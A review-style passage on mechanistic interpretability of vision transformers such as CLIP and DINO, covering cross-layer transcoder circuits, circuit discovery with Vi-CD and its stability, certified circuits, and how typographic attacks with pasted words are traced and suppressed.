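Here x_l is the input vector to the MLP block in layer l, z_l is the list of feature activations, and ŷ_l is the block's predicted output. The function φ sets every entry below a learned threshold to zero, so only a few features are active. The second equation adds up contributions from the features of this layer and all earlier ones.

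Each feature has one encoder vector, which determines when the feature is active, and a separate decoder vector for each layer it can write to. In a twelve-layer ViT, a "wheels" feature in layer 4 (counting from 0) has eight decoder vectors, for layers 4 to 11.

Training works as it does for an ordinary transcoder, except that the prediction errors are summed over all layers. Chen and colleagues found that larger dictionaries with more active features predicted the MLP outputs better, but each feature was less likely to respond to one recognisable thing. They chose 6,144 features per layer, with about 35 active at a time, and trained on 250 million patch and CLS tokens from ImageNet.

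### Reading connections from the weights

Once training is finished, the encoder and decoder vectors are the same for every image. Chen and colleagues use them to calculate how strongly an earlier feature s feeds a later feature t:

w(s → t) = (sum of the decoder vectors of s for the layers between s and t) · (encoder vector of t)

Suppose vectors had only two entries, and "wheels" in layer 4 wrote (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5) into layers 4, 5 and 6. These sum to (2, 0). If a "vehicle" feature in layer 7 has the encoder vector (0.6, 0.8), the weight from "wheels" to "vehicle" is the dot product of the two vectors, 2 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 1.2. Ignoring the rescaling step before the MLP block, each unit of "wheels" adds 1.2 to the input of "vehicle".

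Many large weights are meaningless. A twelve-layer transcoder of this size has 73,728 features, and their vectors share a space of 768 dimensions, so they can't all be at right angles to one another. Two features may have a large weight between them just because their vectors happen to overlap. If the two are never active together, the earlier feature never affects the later one, despite the large weight.

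Chen and colleagues therefore multiply each weight by the share of cases in which both features are active:

ŵ(s → t) = P(s and t both active) × w(s → t)

If "wheels" and "vehicle" are active together in 5% of cases, the weight of 1.2 between them becomes 0.06. A weight of 2 between "wheels" and "coral reef" becomes 0.0002 if the two are active together in only 0.01% of cases.

Chen and colleagues call the resulting graph a global concept circuit and describe it as independent of the input. That is true of w, but ŵ depends partly on the photographs used to calculate its second factor. A collection with many street scenes would strengthen the connections between vehicle parts, even with the same model.

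Attention is a bigger problem for whole objects because a wheel and a window are usually in different patches. The weight w multiplies the decoder and encoder vectors directly, as if both features were at the same token.

For a single input, the strength of a connection can include the effect of attention. *CLT-Forge*, a software library for language models (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), defines this strength as f · J · g, where f is the decoder vector of the earlier feature, g is the encoder vector of the later one, and J is a matrix that describes how a change at the earlier feature's token and layer affects the later feature's token and layer. J includes what the attention heads copy on this input, but the calculation holds their attention weights fixed. The global weight leaves J out, so it shows little about how CLIP combines wheels and windows from different parts of the bus.

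### Removing ten features in 50 classes

Chen and colleagues tested whether the models depend on the global circuits, using 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. For each class, they took the ten earlier features with the largest weights ŵ, replaced their activations with the mean, and measured accuracy. They repeated the test with random features and with features chosen by only one of the two factors in ŵ.

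| Features removed | CLIP | DINO | Supervised ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Ten random features | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Ten with the largest raw weights w | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Ten most often active with the target | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Ten with the largest weights ŵ | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

Removing the ten leading features reduced accuracy the most in every model. In CLIP, accuracy fell by almost two thirds, a striking drop for ten features out of tens of thousands.

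The random features are a rather easy comparison. Only about 35 of a layer's 6,144 features are active on a given token, so a feature picked at random is inactive on more than 99% of tokens, and removing it usually changes very little. CLIP's accuracy even rose by six points, which suggests that changes of a few points mean little here.

Features that are often active with the target are a harder comparison, because they are also present in images of the class. Removing them lowered CLIP's accuracy only to 0.50, while removing the leading features lowered it to 0.22. The combined measure also did better than the raw weights. These results are good evidence that the weights carry information about what the model uses, beyond which features tend to occur together. However, like the removal of graffiti features for freight cars, this test removes features and does not test the connections between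 them.

### Why DINO loses least

DINO's accuracy fell by 14 points, compared with 26 for the supervised ViT and 38 for CLIP. DINO may spread its evidence over more features, so that no ten of them matter very much. The global circuits give this idea some support. DINO's strongest connections run between early and middle layers, where features respond to colours and textures, while CLIP has dense connections between late layers. If many texture features all indicate "school bus", the model can lose ten of them without much harm to its accuracy. CLIP may depend more on a few late features that each represent most of an object.

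In the supervised ViT, connections are mainly between neighbouring layers, and a "cat" feature appears as early as layer 8. Its drop in accuracy was also between those of the other two models, but with only three models, such a pattern could easily be due to chance.

The choice of settings could also explain this difference. Chen and colleagues tuned the dictionary size and sparsity on a CLIP model and used the same settings for the others. If those settings suit DINO badly, its ten leading features may capture less of what DINO uses, and removing them would do less damage however the model stores its evidence. This is a serious possibility because *ViSAEBench* (Gohil, Sheng and Feng), which trained 60 SAEs on the same ImageNet data for five ViTs of the same size, found that SAE quality varied mostly with the ViT. Cross-layer transcoders may well behave similarly.

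DINO's result also depends partly on the classifier added to it. DINO started with the highest accuracy, and its scores for the correct class may have led the next highest by wider margins. If so, equal damage to the class scores would change fewer of its answers.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If DINO spreads its evidence across many features, its accuracy should collapse once 50 or 100 leading features are removed. If the dictionary is the problem, tuning it for DINO should make the first ten removals more damaging. Measuring the class score as well as accuracy would show whether removals lower the correct class's score but leave it the highest because it started with a wide margin.

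### The circuit for one photograph

The global circuit summarises what the model tends to do, while the school bus diagram shows what it did on one image. To build this diagram, Chen and colleagues use attribution patching, which multiplies the earlier feature's activation by the gradient of the later one. They add up the results over all token positions, so the diagram, like the wall clock's circuit, doesn't show where in the image the features were active. They then keep the features that contribute most to the class score and the strongest connections between them.

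The model is CLIP ViT-B/32, whose patches are 32 pixels wide. An image of the usual size has only 49 of them, so a whole wheel can fit into one patch. Recognising a wheel may therefore require combining less information across patches than it would in ViT-B/16.

Chen and colleagues compared these circuits with SAE circuits of the same dictionary size and sparsity. They again used 50 classes, combining all the images of each class. The transcoder circuits scored better on faithfulness and completeness in all three models and at every circuit size. In CLIP, the average advantage was 24.4% on faithfulness and 22.1% on completeness.

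We can't yet conclude that transcoders are better for this job, because Chen and colleagues used the ordinary gradient. In the study of the wall clock, correcting the gradients raised the faithfulness of CLIP's SAE circuits by about 30 points, more than the gap between the two methods here. The fairest test would use corrected gradients for both transcoders and SAEs.

### How closely the transcoder matches CLIP

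A circuit of transcoder features describes a substitute for the MLP blocks, so its value depends on how well the substitute works. Chatzoudis and colleagues tested this by replacing the MLP outputs in CLIP with the transcoder's predictions and leaving attention as it was. Each prediction fed into the next layer, so errors could build up. With the same kind of threshold function that Chen and colleagues used, accuracy on a hundred ImageNet classes was:

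| MLP outputs replaced | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% | 84.3% |
| CLS token only, all layers | 80.9% | 84.5% |
| All tokens, layers 7–11 | 80.2% | 84.3% |
| All tokens, layers 3–11 | 75.1% | 83.0% |
| All tokens, all layers | 71.6% | 83.1% |

The substitute works very well for the CLS token and for late layers. But the CLS token is an easier test than it appears, because it still gets its information from patches that the original MLP blocks processed. Most of the loss comes from the patch tokens in early and middle layers, where the model detects colours, shapes and parts. In ViT-B/32, the model behind the school bus circuit, full replacement lowers the score by almost nine points.

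Transcoders also predict some layers better than others. On a different set of images, Chatzoudis and colleagues' transcoder for ViT-B/32 captured more of the variance in the first and last layers than around layers 7 to 9, where it captured about 80 to 86%, depending on the version. In Chen and colleagues' transcoder for the same model, layers 4 to 7 mostly contain shapes and parts, and layers 8 to 11 mostly contain objects. The predictions are therefore worst at about the depth where the model combines wheels and windows into a vehicle. Chen and colleagues' transcoder, which produced the school bus circuit, has half as many features per layer as Chatzoudis and colleagues', so it may fit less well.

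They also measured how much each earlier layer contributes to a prediction. For patch tokens, most of the prediction came from features in the same layer. For the CLS token, it came from many layers, including early ones, so "yellow" in layer 1 could in principle contribute directly to the CLS token's last MLP output. These scores don't identify what each layer's features represent.

Accurate predictions don't guarantee the right circuit, either. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests the method on a small logical network whose workings are known. The transcoder could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that gave the same output. The usual sparsity penalties can encourage this, because an intermediate feature such as "vehicle" adds to the penalty whenever it is active. The transcoder can avoid that added penalty if "wheels"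 and "windows" write their effects directly into later layers.

Transcoders trained one layer at a time have roughly the opposite fault, because they repeat features. The school bus circuit contains a step from parts to vehicles, so the transcoder hasn't removed every intermediate stage. But the number of steps in the circuit diagram is poor evidence of how many steps CLIP takes.

### Finding shortcuts without human labels

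Chen and colleagues also used the global circuits to look for shortcuts, which are features a model relies on that aren't part of the object. They searched for features with a strong connection to a class but low co-activation on images of that class from three datasets. In the supervised ViT, they found graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds, both of which researchers already knew about.

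Chen and colleagues introduced the co-activation factor because a large raw weight between features that are rarely active together is often an accident. A known shortcut and an accidental overlap can therefore look much alike in the search, and researchers have to remove the feature to tell them apart. Two known shortcuts show that the method can work, but not how many of its other suggestions would be false alarms.

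### Waterbirds on land

The standard test for background shortcuts is Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which waterbirds mostly appear against water and landbirds against land. A classifier trained on these photographs tends to use the background, and does worst on waterbirds in front of land. *ConceptScope* (2025) detects this bias from SAE features alone, without a circuit. Removing the bias is a better test of whether the features affect the model's answers.

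Chen and colleagues built one circuit from training images with water backgrounds and another from images with land backgrounds. They assumed that features in both circuits identify the birds and that features in only one belong to the background. They then replaced the presumed background features with mean activations while a linear classifier on CLIP ViT-B/32 made its predictions.

| Method | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
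|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| Random active features removed | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| SAE | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| SAE with a different sparsity rule | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| SpLiCE | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.95 | 0.71 |

SpLiCE, an earlier method, edits only the final representation and needs a person to choose the background concepts. The transcoder method makes this choice automatically and was more accurate on waterbirds, but it lost three points of accuracy on landbirds.

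Removing random active features made the classifier call almost everything a landbird, so an intervention can raise accuracy on one group by shifting all answers in one direction. Such a shift is unlikely to explain the transcoder's gain on waterbirds, which is much larger than its loss on landbirds. But the comparison leaves out both groups of birds on water backgrounds. These groups matter because the method also removes water features, and most images with water backgrounds show waterbirds. A feature for webbed feet might appear only in the water circuit, and the method would then discard it as background.

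### ViSAE's probing images and edits

ViSAE tries to improve the features themselves. ImageNet mostly shows whole objects in ordinary scenes, so it is an inefficient source of clear examples of colours, textures or actions. *Inside the Visual Mind* replaces it with 64,000 probing images and a vocabulary of 16,000 concepts. The concepts are grouped according to a rough division of the brain's visual system: colours and edges, textures and shapes, objects and parts, and motions and relations. The new image set covers concepts 20 times as efficiently as ImageNet, and the vocabulary makes feature labels 28.7% more accurate than existing vocabularies do.

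On Waterbirds, ViSAE improved accuracy on the worst group by 48.2%. Assuming accuracy started at 0.48, as in the transcoder study, a relative gain of 48.2% would raise it to 0.71, the same as the transcoder's, while a gain of 48.2 percentage points would raise it to 0.96. Either would be far better than the 0.53 that Chen and colleagues obtained with an ordinary SAE, so the training images and the choice of features to edit may matter as much as the choice between SAEs and transcoders.

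One edited photograph allows a closer look at how the evidence combines. CLIP's classifier gave a waterbird on land a 54% probability of being a landbird. The four strongest features were "bird" at 7.09, "water" at 3.90, "tree" at 2.53 and "rock" at 2.46. Li and colleagues changed only the last two:

| "Tree" and "rock" | Landbird | Waterbird |
|---|---|---|
| Both raised to 5 | 94% | 6% |
| Unchanged | 54% | 46% |
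| Both set to 0 | 11% | 89% |

We can convert these probabilities to log-odds, the scale on which separate contributions to the class scores add up. Raising the two features by a total of 5.01 increases the log-odds of "landbird" by 2.6, and lowering them by a total of 4.99 reduces it by 2.3. The effect per unit is nearly the same in both directions, which is roughly what we would expect if the model simply added the evidence from the background to the evidence from the bird.

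A threshold at either end would have produced a bend, as in the racing-car unit. Three points on one photograph are only weak evidence, and the edit changed "tree" and "rock" together, so it can't show whether they interact. Repeating the edit with "bird" at half strength would test whether the effect of the background depends on the evidence for the bird. The same edit on "yellow" and "wheels" would show whether CLIP adds up the evidence for a school bus or needs both.

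## Corgis and revolvers: circuits as connections between heads and MLP blocks

The school bus circuits are described in terms of concepts such as "wheels" and "vehicle", but they don't show which parts of the network pass the information along. Żukowska and colleagues mapped these parts with Vi-CD (Automatic Visual Circuit Discovery), a method that looks for the connections between attention heads and MLP blocks that a ViT needs to recognise a class such as corgi or revolver. They applied it to a supervised ViT-B and to OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, an openly trained version of CLIP.

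### Drawing the graph

ViT-B has twelve layers of twelve heads, and each head has separate inputs for its queries, keys and values. That gives it 32,491 connections through the residual stream, which is a lot to test one by one.

Vi-CD simplifies the graph by giving all the heads in a layer one shared input. Each earlier component then has one connection to that layer's attention instead of 36, which reduces the total to about 2,000. But a circuit can't show which of the twelve heads uses a signal, or whether the signal affects where a head attends or what the head copies.

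### Taking the dog out of the photograph

For each class, Vi-CD uses 128 photographs that the model classifies correctly, each paired with a copy in which inpainting software has replaced the object with background. Vi-CD tests a connection by swapping its signal from the original photograph for its signal from the copy.

The background is the same in both pictures, so a connection that carries only background gets almost the same signal from each and drops out of the circuit. Żukowska and colleagues wanted this because it keeps the circuit focused on the object, but it also hides some shortcuts. The eucalyptus around a koala would stay in both pictures, so the circuit would not include the model's reliance on it. Graffiti on a freight car would disappear with the car, so a connection that carries the graffiti would look like part of recognising the car.

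### A search with four connections

The search adapts ACDC, a method for language models that Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. It starts at the output and works back towards the input. If replacing a connection's signal barely changes the result, the search keeps the replacement for the remaining steps. Otherwise it restores the original signal. ACDC measures the change in the model's whole output distribution, while Vi-CD uses the target class's score to find class circuits.

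Suppose an invented model gives a photograph of a corgi on grass a corgi score of 8. Connections A and B both report the dog's pointed ears to an MLP block, which adds 4 to the score if it hears from at least one of them. C reports the muzzle and adds 3. D reports the grass and adds 1. Without the dog, only the grass is left, and the score is 1. If the search drops any connection that changes the score by less than 0.5, it goes like this:

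| Connection replaced | Score before | Score after | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (ears) | 8 | 8 | Drop |
| B (ears) | 8 | 4 | Keep |
| C (muzzle) | 8 | 5 | Keep |
| D (grass) | 8 | 8 | Drop |

The circuit consists of B and C, and it reproduces the full score. If the search had tested B before A, the circuit would have been A and C, which is just as faithful.

A and B form an OR, and this kind of search keeps only one of them. Chen and colleagues, in their work on AND and OR connections, prove that the smallest fully faithful circuit contains every connection of an AND or a sum but only one from each OR. Such a circuit can still fail the completeness test. Removing B and C from the full model leaves a score of 5, because A still carries information about the ears.

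Denoising, which starts from the picture without the dog, would find both connections, because restoring either one raises the score from 1 to 5. However, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, denoising misses the inputs of an AND.

### What the gradient methods do with the same case

Vi-CD has to run the model at least once for every connection. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) introduced edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effects of all connections together. EAP applies the attribution patching formula to each connection, multiplying the change in the earlier component's output by the gradient of the score with respect to the later component's input.

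The estimates are rough. In the original study's comparison with real patching, they accounted for only 27% of the variation in the true effects.

For the corgi, EAP misses the ears. The gradients of an OR are zero while both inputs are active, so EAP drops both connections, and its circuit scores only 4.

EAP-IG, from *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), averages the gradient over several points between the two pictures. Suppose the ear signals fade evenly from 1 to 0 along the way and the MLP block computes 4 × min(1, A + B). The gradient is 0 over the half of the path nearer the photograph and 4 over the other half, so it averages 2. EAP-IG therefore assigns an effect of 2 to both A and B and 3 to C, and keeps all three.

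Its circuit is larger than Vi-CD's, but it includes the backup connection that Vi-CD left out. A smaller circuit is easier to read, but it may omit part of what the model does.

### Fewer than 10% of the connections

On the supervised ViT-B, Vi-CD's circuits reached near-perfect accuracy with fewer than 10% of the connections, or about 200 by the count above. They were roughly ten times sparser than EAP-IG circuits of similar accuracy. EAP did little better than removing connections at random. On OpenCLIP, the other methods' circuits had low accuracy until they included far more of the network.

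Redundant connections may explain part of the gap, as in the invented case, and noisy gradients probably explain some of it too. Żukowska and colleagues compared Vi-CD only with EAP, EAP-IG and random removal, and using more points in EAP-IG's average made little difference. A version with the gradient correction from the wall clock study would be a stronger baseline.

Accuracy on one class is also a lenient measure. A circuit that labelled every picture "corgi" would get a perfect score on pictures of corgis. Żukowska and colleagues also merged the circuits of two classes and found that the combination could tell the classes apart without further training, which partly addresses this problem.

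When run directly on pairs of classes, the search mostly found connections that had already appeared in circuits for both classes, so a good part of a "church" circuit may consist of general connections that the model also uses to recognise golf balls.

### Which classes share connections

In OpenCLIP, the circuit for Pembroke corgis is much more similar to the one for Cardigan corgis than to those for revolvers or tench, a kind of fish. The revolver circuit is closest to the circuits for rifles and assault rifles. The backgrounds can't easily explain this, because inpainting leaves them in place. The model evidently uses many of the same connections for similar objects.

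Two breeds of corgi have similar ears, fur, legs and colours, and any of these could explain the shared connections. We can't tell from this comparison whether the connections carry "dog" as a category or just the visual details that dogs share.

### Twenty circuits for the same class

Żukowska and colleagues also repeated the search 20 times for each of ten classes, with a new sample of 128 photographs each time. They compared the results by dividing the number of shared connections by the number in either circuit:

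overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The overlap was between 0.6 and 0.8. Random circuits of 200 connections would have an overlap of only about 0.05, so the search clearly finds something consistent. But two circuits of that size with an overlap of 0.6 share 150 connections, so a quarter of each circuit is missing from the other.

Connections that start at attention heads were the least stable, and most appeared in fewer than half of the runs. Only attention moves information between patches, so the part of the circuit that combines a corgi's ears and legs into a whole object is the least reliable.

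### Redundant routes or an unstable search?

Żukowska and colleagues think the variation reflects real redundancy, in which several overlapping sets of connections can do the same job. The corgi's ears show how this could happen. But redundancy alone wouldn't produce different circuits. If the search always tested A before B, it would drop A every time and return the same circuit. Something else has to vary, such as the photographs or the order of the tests.

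The circuit ACDC finds depends on the order in which it tests heads. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) changed only the order in which ACDC tested the heads within each layer of GPT-2. The resulting circuits had 353 connections on average. Of the 608 connections that appeared in at least one circuit, only 174 appeared in all of them.

The choice of photographs also affects the circuit. Vi-CD's circuits became steadily more alike as Żukowska and colleagues increased the sample from 8 photographs to 128, so at least some of the variation comes from small samples. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that a connection's effect can vary a lot between inputs even when measured exactly, with a standard deviation often close to half the mean. With EAP, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

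When they resampled the data and repeated the search with EAP-IG, the average overlap was 0.561. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, which Vi-CD reaches only at the top of its range. They also caution that instability is consistent with the existence of several valid circuits but doesn't prove it.

The best evidence for redundancy comes from language models. Chen, Jin and colleagues searched GPT-2 for circuits that complete a sentence with the correct one of two names, and penalised any overlap with circuits they had already found. They found two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that shared only 96. Each was 100% accurate with the rest of the network switched off.

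It is less clear that the model normally uses the two circuits separately. Removing the first circuit reduced accuracy to 46%, about the level of guessing, although 93% of the second circuit's connections were still in place. Either the 96 connections the circuits share are crucial, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the network is inactive.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different sentence templates activate distinct circuits. A third possibility is that corgis photographed from the front and from the side similarly use different connections. Each sample of 128 photographs would then contain a different mix of views, so the circuits would vary even if the model had no redundant routes and the search worked perfectly.

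An experiment on two corgi circuits could help separate these explanations. It would remove from the full model the connections found only in the first circuit, then those found only in the second, then both sets together. If the sets are redundant, removing either one alone should do little damage and removing both should do a lot, as with A and B. If the differences are mostly noise, even removing both should be fairly harmless. Repeating the test separately on front and side views would check the third explanation.

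### What Certified Circuits guarantees

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) leaves unstable components out of the circuit. Its procedure works with any circuit-finding method. It repeatedly deletes a random part of the image set, runs the search on the remaining images and counts how often each component is selected. Components selected in nearly all runs are "certified in", and those rejected in nearly all runs are "certified out". The procedure abstains on the rest and excludes them from the circuit.

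The guarantee is that a certified decision will stay the same if someone makes up to r changes to the image set, where each change adds, removes or replaces one image:

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

Here p is the probability of deleting an image and τ is the share of runs that must agree. For vision models, Anani and colleagues normally use 50 images per class, 1,000 runs, p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95. The formula gives 1.17, so r is 1. With 99.9% confidence, altering any one of the 50 images would not change any certified decision.

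This guarantee is narrow, since two of Vi-CD's samples could differ in all 128 photographs. A larger r requires deleting more images in each run, so the method needs more images to start with. At r = 59, it deletes 99% of them, which would leave an average of half an image from a set of 50. This setting worked well on ResNet-101, a convolutional network, with 1,000 images per class.

The guarantee also concerns the selection procedure, not the model's reasons for its answer. If the search picked A in half the runs and B in the rest, the method would abstain on both, and the certified circuit would contain nothing about the corgi's ears. If the search always tested A first, the method would certify B as part of the circuit and A as outside it, although either would suffice. A certificate therefore can't show whether a model has redundant routes.

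Leaving out unstable components seems to remove some irrelevant ones. In ResNet-101's circuit for digital watches, the certified units respond to watch faces and dials, while many of the units the method abstained on respond to hands and wrists.

The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. The certified circuits for ResNet-101 classified 95% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits and 78% for the full model, but each circuit was tested only on images assigned to its own class. The circuits even scored 98% on ImageNet-O, a collection of objects outside ImageNet's thousand classes, so that score can't reflect correct recognition. More likely, a circuit built for one class tends to answer with that class.

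The method has not yet been tried on the kind of circuit that Vi-CD finds. In ViT-B/16, Anani and colleagues certified the output channels of MLP blocks, and accuracy improved by at most about two percentage points. They certified connections only in GPT-2 small, where the circuits matched EAP-IG's accuracy with 38 to 75% fewer connections.

Doing the same with Vi-CD would take a lot of computation. For ResNet-101, 1,000 runs took only 2.4 times as long as one because each image's scores were computed once and reused. In Vi-CD, each test depends on the results of earlier ones, so this saving wouldn't be available.

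### Routes without contents

Even a perfectly stable Vi-CD circuit would not show what its signals mean. It might show that the corgi score depends on a connection from a head in layer 3 to the MLP block in layer 7, but the signal could represent pointed ears, orange fur or the outline of a dog, and it could come from any part of the picture.

To help label the connections, experimenters could break down the signal on each one into SAE features, with and without the dog, and see which features change. They could also choose pairs of pictures that differ in only one respect. Żukowska and colleagues did this for printed text by pairing ordinary photographs with copies that had words pasted onto them.

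## Words pasted on a photograph: the pathway for printed text

If someone sticks a note saying "iPad" on an apple, CLIP may lean towards calling the apple an iPad. Researchers call this a typographic attack. It is a security problem but also a useful experiment. In an ordinary photograph, printed words usually match the object. A school bus has both the shape of a bus and the words "SCHOOL BUS", so a correct answer doesn't show which the model used. A misleading word supports a different answer from the object's shape, and an experimenter can add or remove it without changing the rest of the picture.

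### Why CLIP reads

CLIP's training rewards any signal that helps match an image with its caption, and printed words often do. Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, suggest that the model confuses words with objects because text on products, signs and labels often appears next to the thing it names.

*Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2023) measured how often images contain text that their captions repeat in LAION-2B, the collection of two billion image-caption pairs used to train many OpenCLIP models. Lin and colleagues detected text in 54.6% of the images. About 15% of all caption words also appeared in the picture, or 30% if near matches count. *Less is More* (2023) reports text in about 40% of the images in another web collection. When Lin and colleagues trained models on pairs whose captions repeated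 the printed words, the models learned to spot text but did badly on most other image-text tasks. A supervised ViT is trained without captions, so its training does much less to teach it to read.

### From multimodal neurons to a text circuit

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes neurons in CLIP that respond both to a thing and to its written name. OpenAI, which developed CLIP, gives the example of one that responds to a picture of a spider, the printed word "spider" and the character Spider-Man. Another responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", and the researchers used it to make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank.

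These neurons belong to a convolutional version of CLIP. A smaller model of the same type has a unit in its last layer that responds to both the word "you" and bloody wounds. The unit adds two inputs: the previous layer's output, which responds to "you", and the output of the last convolution, which responds to wounds. The word and the image therefore stay separate until this addition. It is unclear why the network combines them. On an artificial image designed to activate the unit, the "you" input supplied 99.66% of the total. Such mixtures seem to be rare in that layer, where about 86% of the units took over 90% of their input from the previous layer.

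Later tests found only a limited overlap in how CLIP represents words and pictures, even though some of its neurons respond to both. Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues (2022), in *Language-biased image classification*, pasted object names onto photographs and showed them to a CLIP ViT-B/32. When the pasted word was one of the possible answers, the model changed its answer on 74% of the images. People doing a similar task are slower when the word is related in meaning to the object, but the words that changed CLIP's answer were no closer in meaning to the object than the words that didn't. Lemesle and colleagues conclude that the image encoder represents written words separately from pictured things.

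Materzyńska and colleagues found some overlap between how CLIP represents objects and how it represents their printed names. CLIP could match an ImageNet photograph with a picture of its printed class name 10.6% of the time, which is poor but far better than guessing. It could also match printed nonsense strings with their spellings, so it can read without knowing what a word means. They then trained a projection that discards the directions of CLIP's final image vector that carry spelling. This almost eliminated CLIP's ability to match printed words with their text, cutting accuracy from 76% to 1%. Accuracy on photographs with pasted words rose from 33% to 41%, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 57% to 50%.

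In *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) added text naming the wrong colour to images of traffic lights, then asked CLIP whether the lights were red or green. CLIP was right only 3% of the time, against the 50% expected from guessing, so it was almost always following the text. The team used a gradient method similar to attribution patching to find a circuit of text neurons inside the network. Removing 6% of the connections in one layer raised accuracy to 87%. However, this task has only two possible answers, so it is a narrow test of whether the model can still recognise objects.

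### Suppressing text along a circuit

Żukowska and colleagues gave OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 a much wider choice of answers, all thousand ImageNet classes. They ran the same search used for corgis and revolvers, this time on photographs with and without pasted words, and kept the connections the model needed to give the pasted word as its answer.

The researchers tried 29 class names and chose 13 that often misled the model. The word "orange" in large letters became the model's answer on 56.5% of photographs, while "projectile" never did. The words appeared in three layouts: one large word that left most of the object visible, many small words, and text around the border.

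To weaken the text signal, the team compared each component's output with and without the word. They scaled the outputs to the same length, subtracted one from the other and averaged the differences over many pairs. The result is a direction v for each token position. When the model processes a new photograph, the method removes part of the output h that lies along this direction:

c = (h · v) / ‖v‖²

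h_new = h − α · max(0, c) · v

α is the strength of the suppression. If v is (2, 0) and h is (3, 4), then c is 6/4 = 1.5, and with α at 0.5 the new output is (3, 4) − 0.5 × 1.5 × (2, 0) = (1.5, 4). With α at 1 it is (0, 4), which has no component along the text direction. An output that points away from the text direction, such as (−3, 4), has a negative c and stays unchanged.

| Measure, before → after suppression | Large text | Small text | Border text |
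|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted word given as the answer | 39.1% → 2.8% | 39.4% → 1.6% | 39.5% → 3.1% |
| Accuracy with pasted words | 34.7% → 50.0% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 34.4% → 45.0% |
| Accuracy on ordinary photographs | 57.0% → 55.8% | 57.1% → 55.7% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

Żukowska and colleagues report results at the strength that reduces these errors by about 90%, so the fall in the first row is less impressive than it looks. The accuracies are more informative. With large text, the model recovers about two thirds of the accuracy it had lost to the pasted words, while its accuracy on ordinary photographs falls by only 1.2 points. Some of the accuracy it doesn't recover may be lost because the letters cover useful parts of the picture.

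Suppressing the border-text circuit lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs by 7.2 points. Żukowska and colleagues attribute this to border text being a more intrusive change to the image, but it may have another cause. In their separate test of individual words, the average error rates for the words with detailed results were about 67% for border text, 61% for small text and 39% for large text. The suppression results start from about 39% in all three layouts, which suggests that the team may have tested every circuit on large text. If so, the border circuit needed a higher suppression strength because it was tested on a layout it didn't come from.

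### Random circuits and early layers

To check whether suppression reduces errors just by disturbing the model, the team applied the same procedure to random sets of connections of the same size. As the strength increased, accuracy fell about as much as with the text circuit, but the model still answered with the pasted word almost as often as before unless the suppression was strong. Suppressing connections chosen only from outside the circuit reduced the errors even less, and strong suppression up to the middle layers sometimes made them more frequent. The text circuit therefore contains something specific to the attack.

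Intervening on connections into the early layers alone also cut the errors while preserving most of the accuracy, so the information that later layers need for reading the word must already pass through identifiable connections early on.

The experiment does not show how general the text signal is. Each direction comes from photographs with one particular word, so the direction for "orange" may represent printed text in general, the spelling of "orange" or the idea of an orange. If it represents the idea, suppressing it might also stop the model from recognising the fruit. Accuracy over all of ImageNet would barely change, because oranges are one class in a thousand. It would help to measure accuracy on photographs of real oranges, and to test whether suppressing the "orange" direction also reduces errors caused by the word "church".

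### Eight heads that carry words to the CLS token

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, looked for attention heads that handle any printed word. They first trained linear classifiers on the CLS token at each layer of several OpenCLIP ViTs, one to name the object and one to name the pasted word. Accuracy for the object rose gradually across the layers, while accuracy for the word stayed low in the first half of the network and then rose sharply, to over 99% by the last layer.

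To find the heads responsible, they added text to the bottom two rows of patches in 10,000 photographs. For each head, they measured how much of the CLS token's attention to patches went to the text:

text share = (attention to text patches) / (attention to all patches)

If 0.4 of a head's total attention falls on image patches, including 0.3 on patches with text, text's share of the patch attention is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. In ViT-B, a few heads, all in the second half of the network, had far higher shares than the rest.

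High attention to text doesn't prove that a head affects the answer, so Hufe and colleagues switched heads off in order of their scores. This stopped each head from writing to the CLS token but left its effect on the patches. They included a head in the circuit only if switching it off improved accuracy on photographs with pasted words, and stopped when accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by one percentage point. In ViT-B, this selected 8 of the 144 heads.

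They compared this with a simple alternative, software that finds text in the picture and blurs it. These are the accuracies for ViT-B on a hundred ImageNet classes, along with a test in which the model has to pick the right spelling of a printed word from a short list:

| Test | Unchanged | Eight heads off | Text blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 74.4% | 75.0% | 74.3% |
| Photographs with pasted words | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% |
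| Reading printed words | 55.5% | 25.0% | – |

Switching off eight heads more than halves the model's reading score without harming object recognition. This is the clearest evidence that CLIP has a partly separate pathway for text. The heads also account for about 92% of the improvement from blurring. In ViT-G, a larger model, the figure is only 67%, so more of the text must reach the answer by other routes. Some of those routes may run through heads that also carry information about objects, which the one-point limit would have excluded from the circuit.

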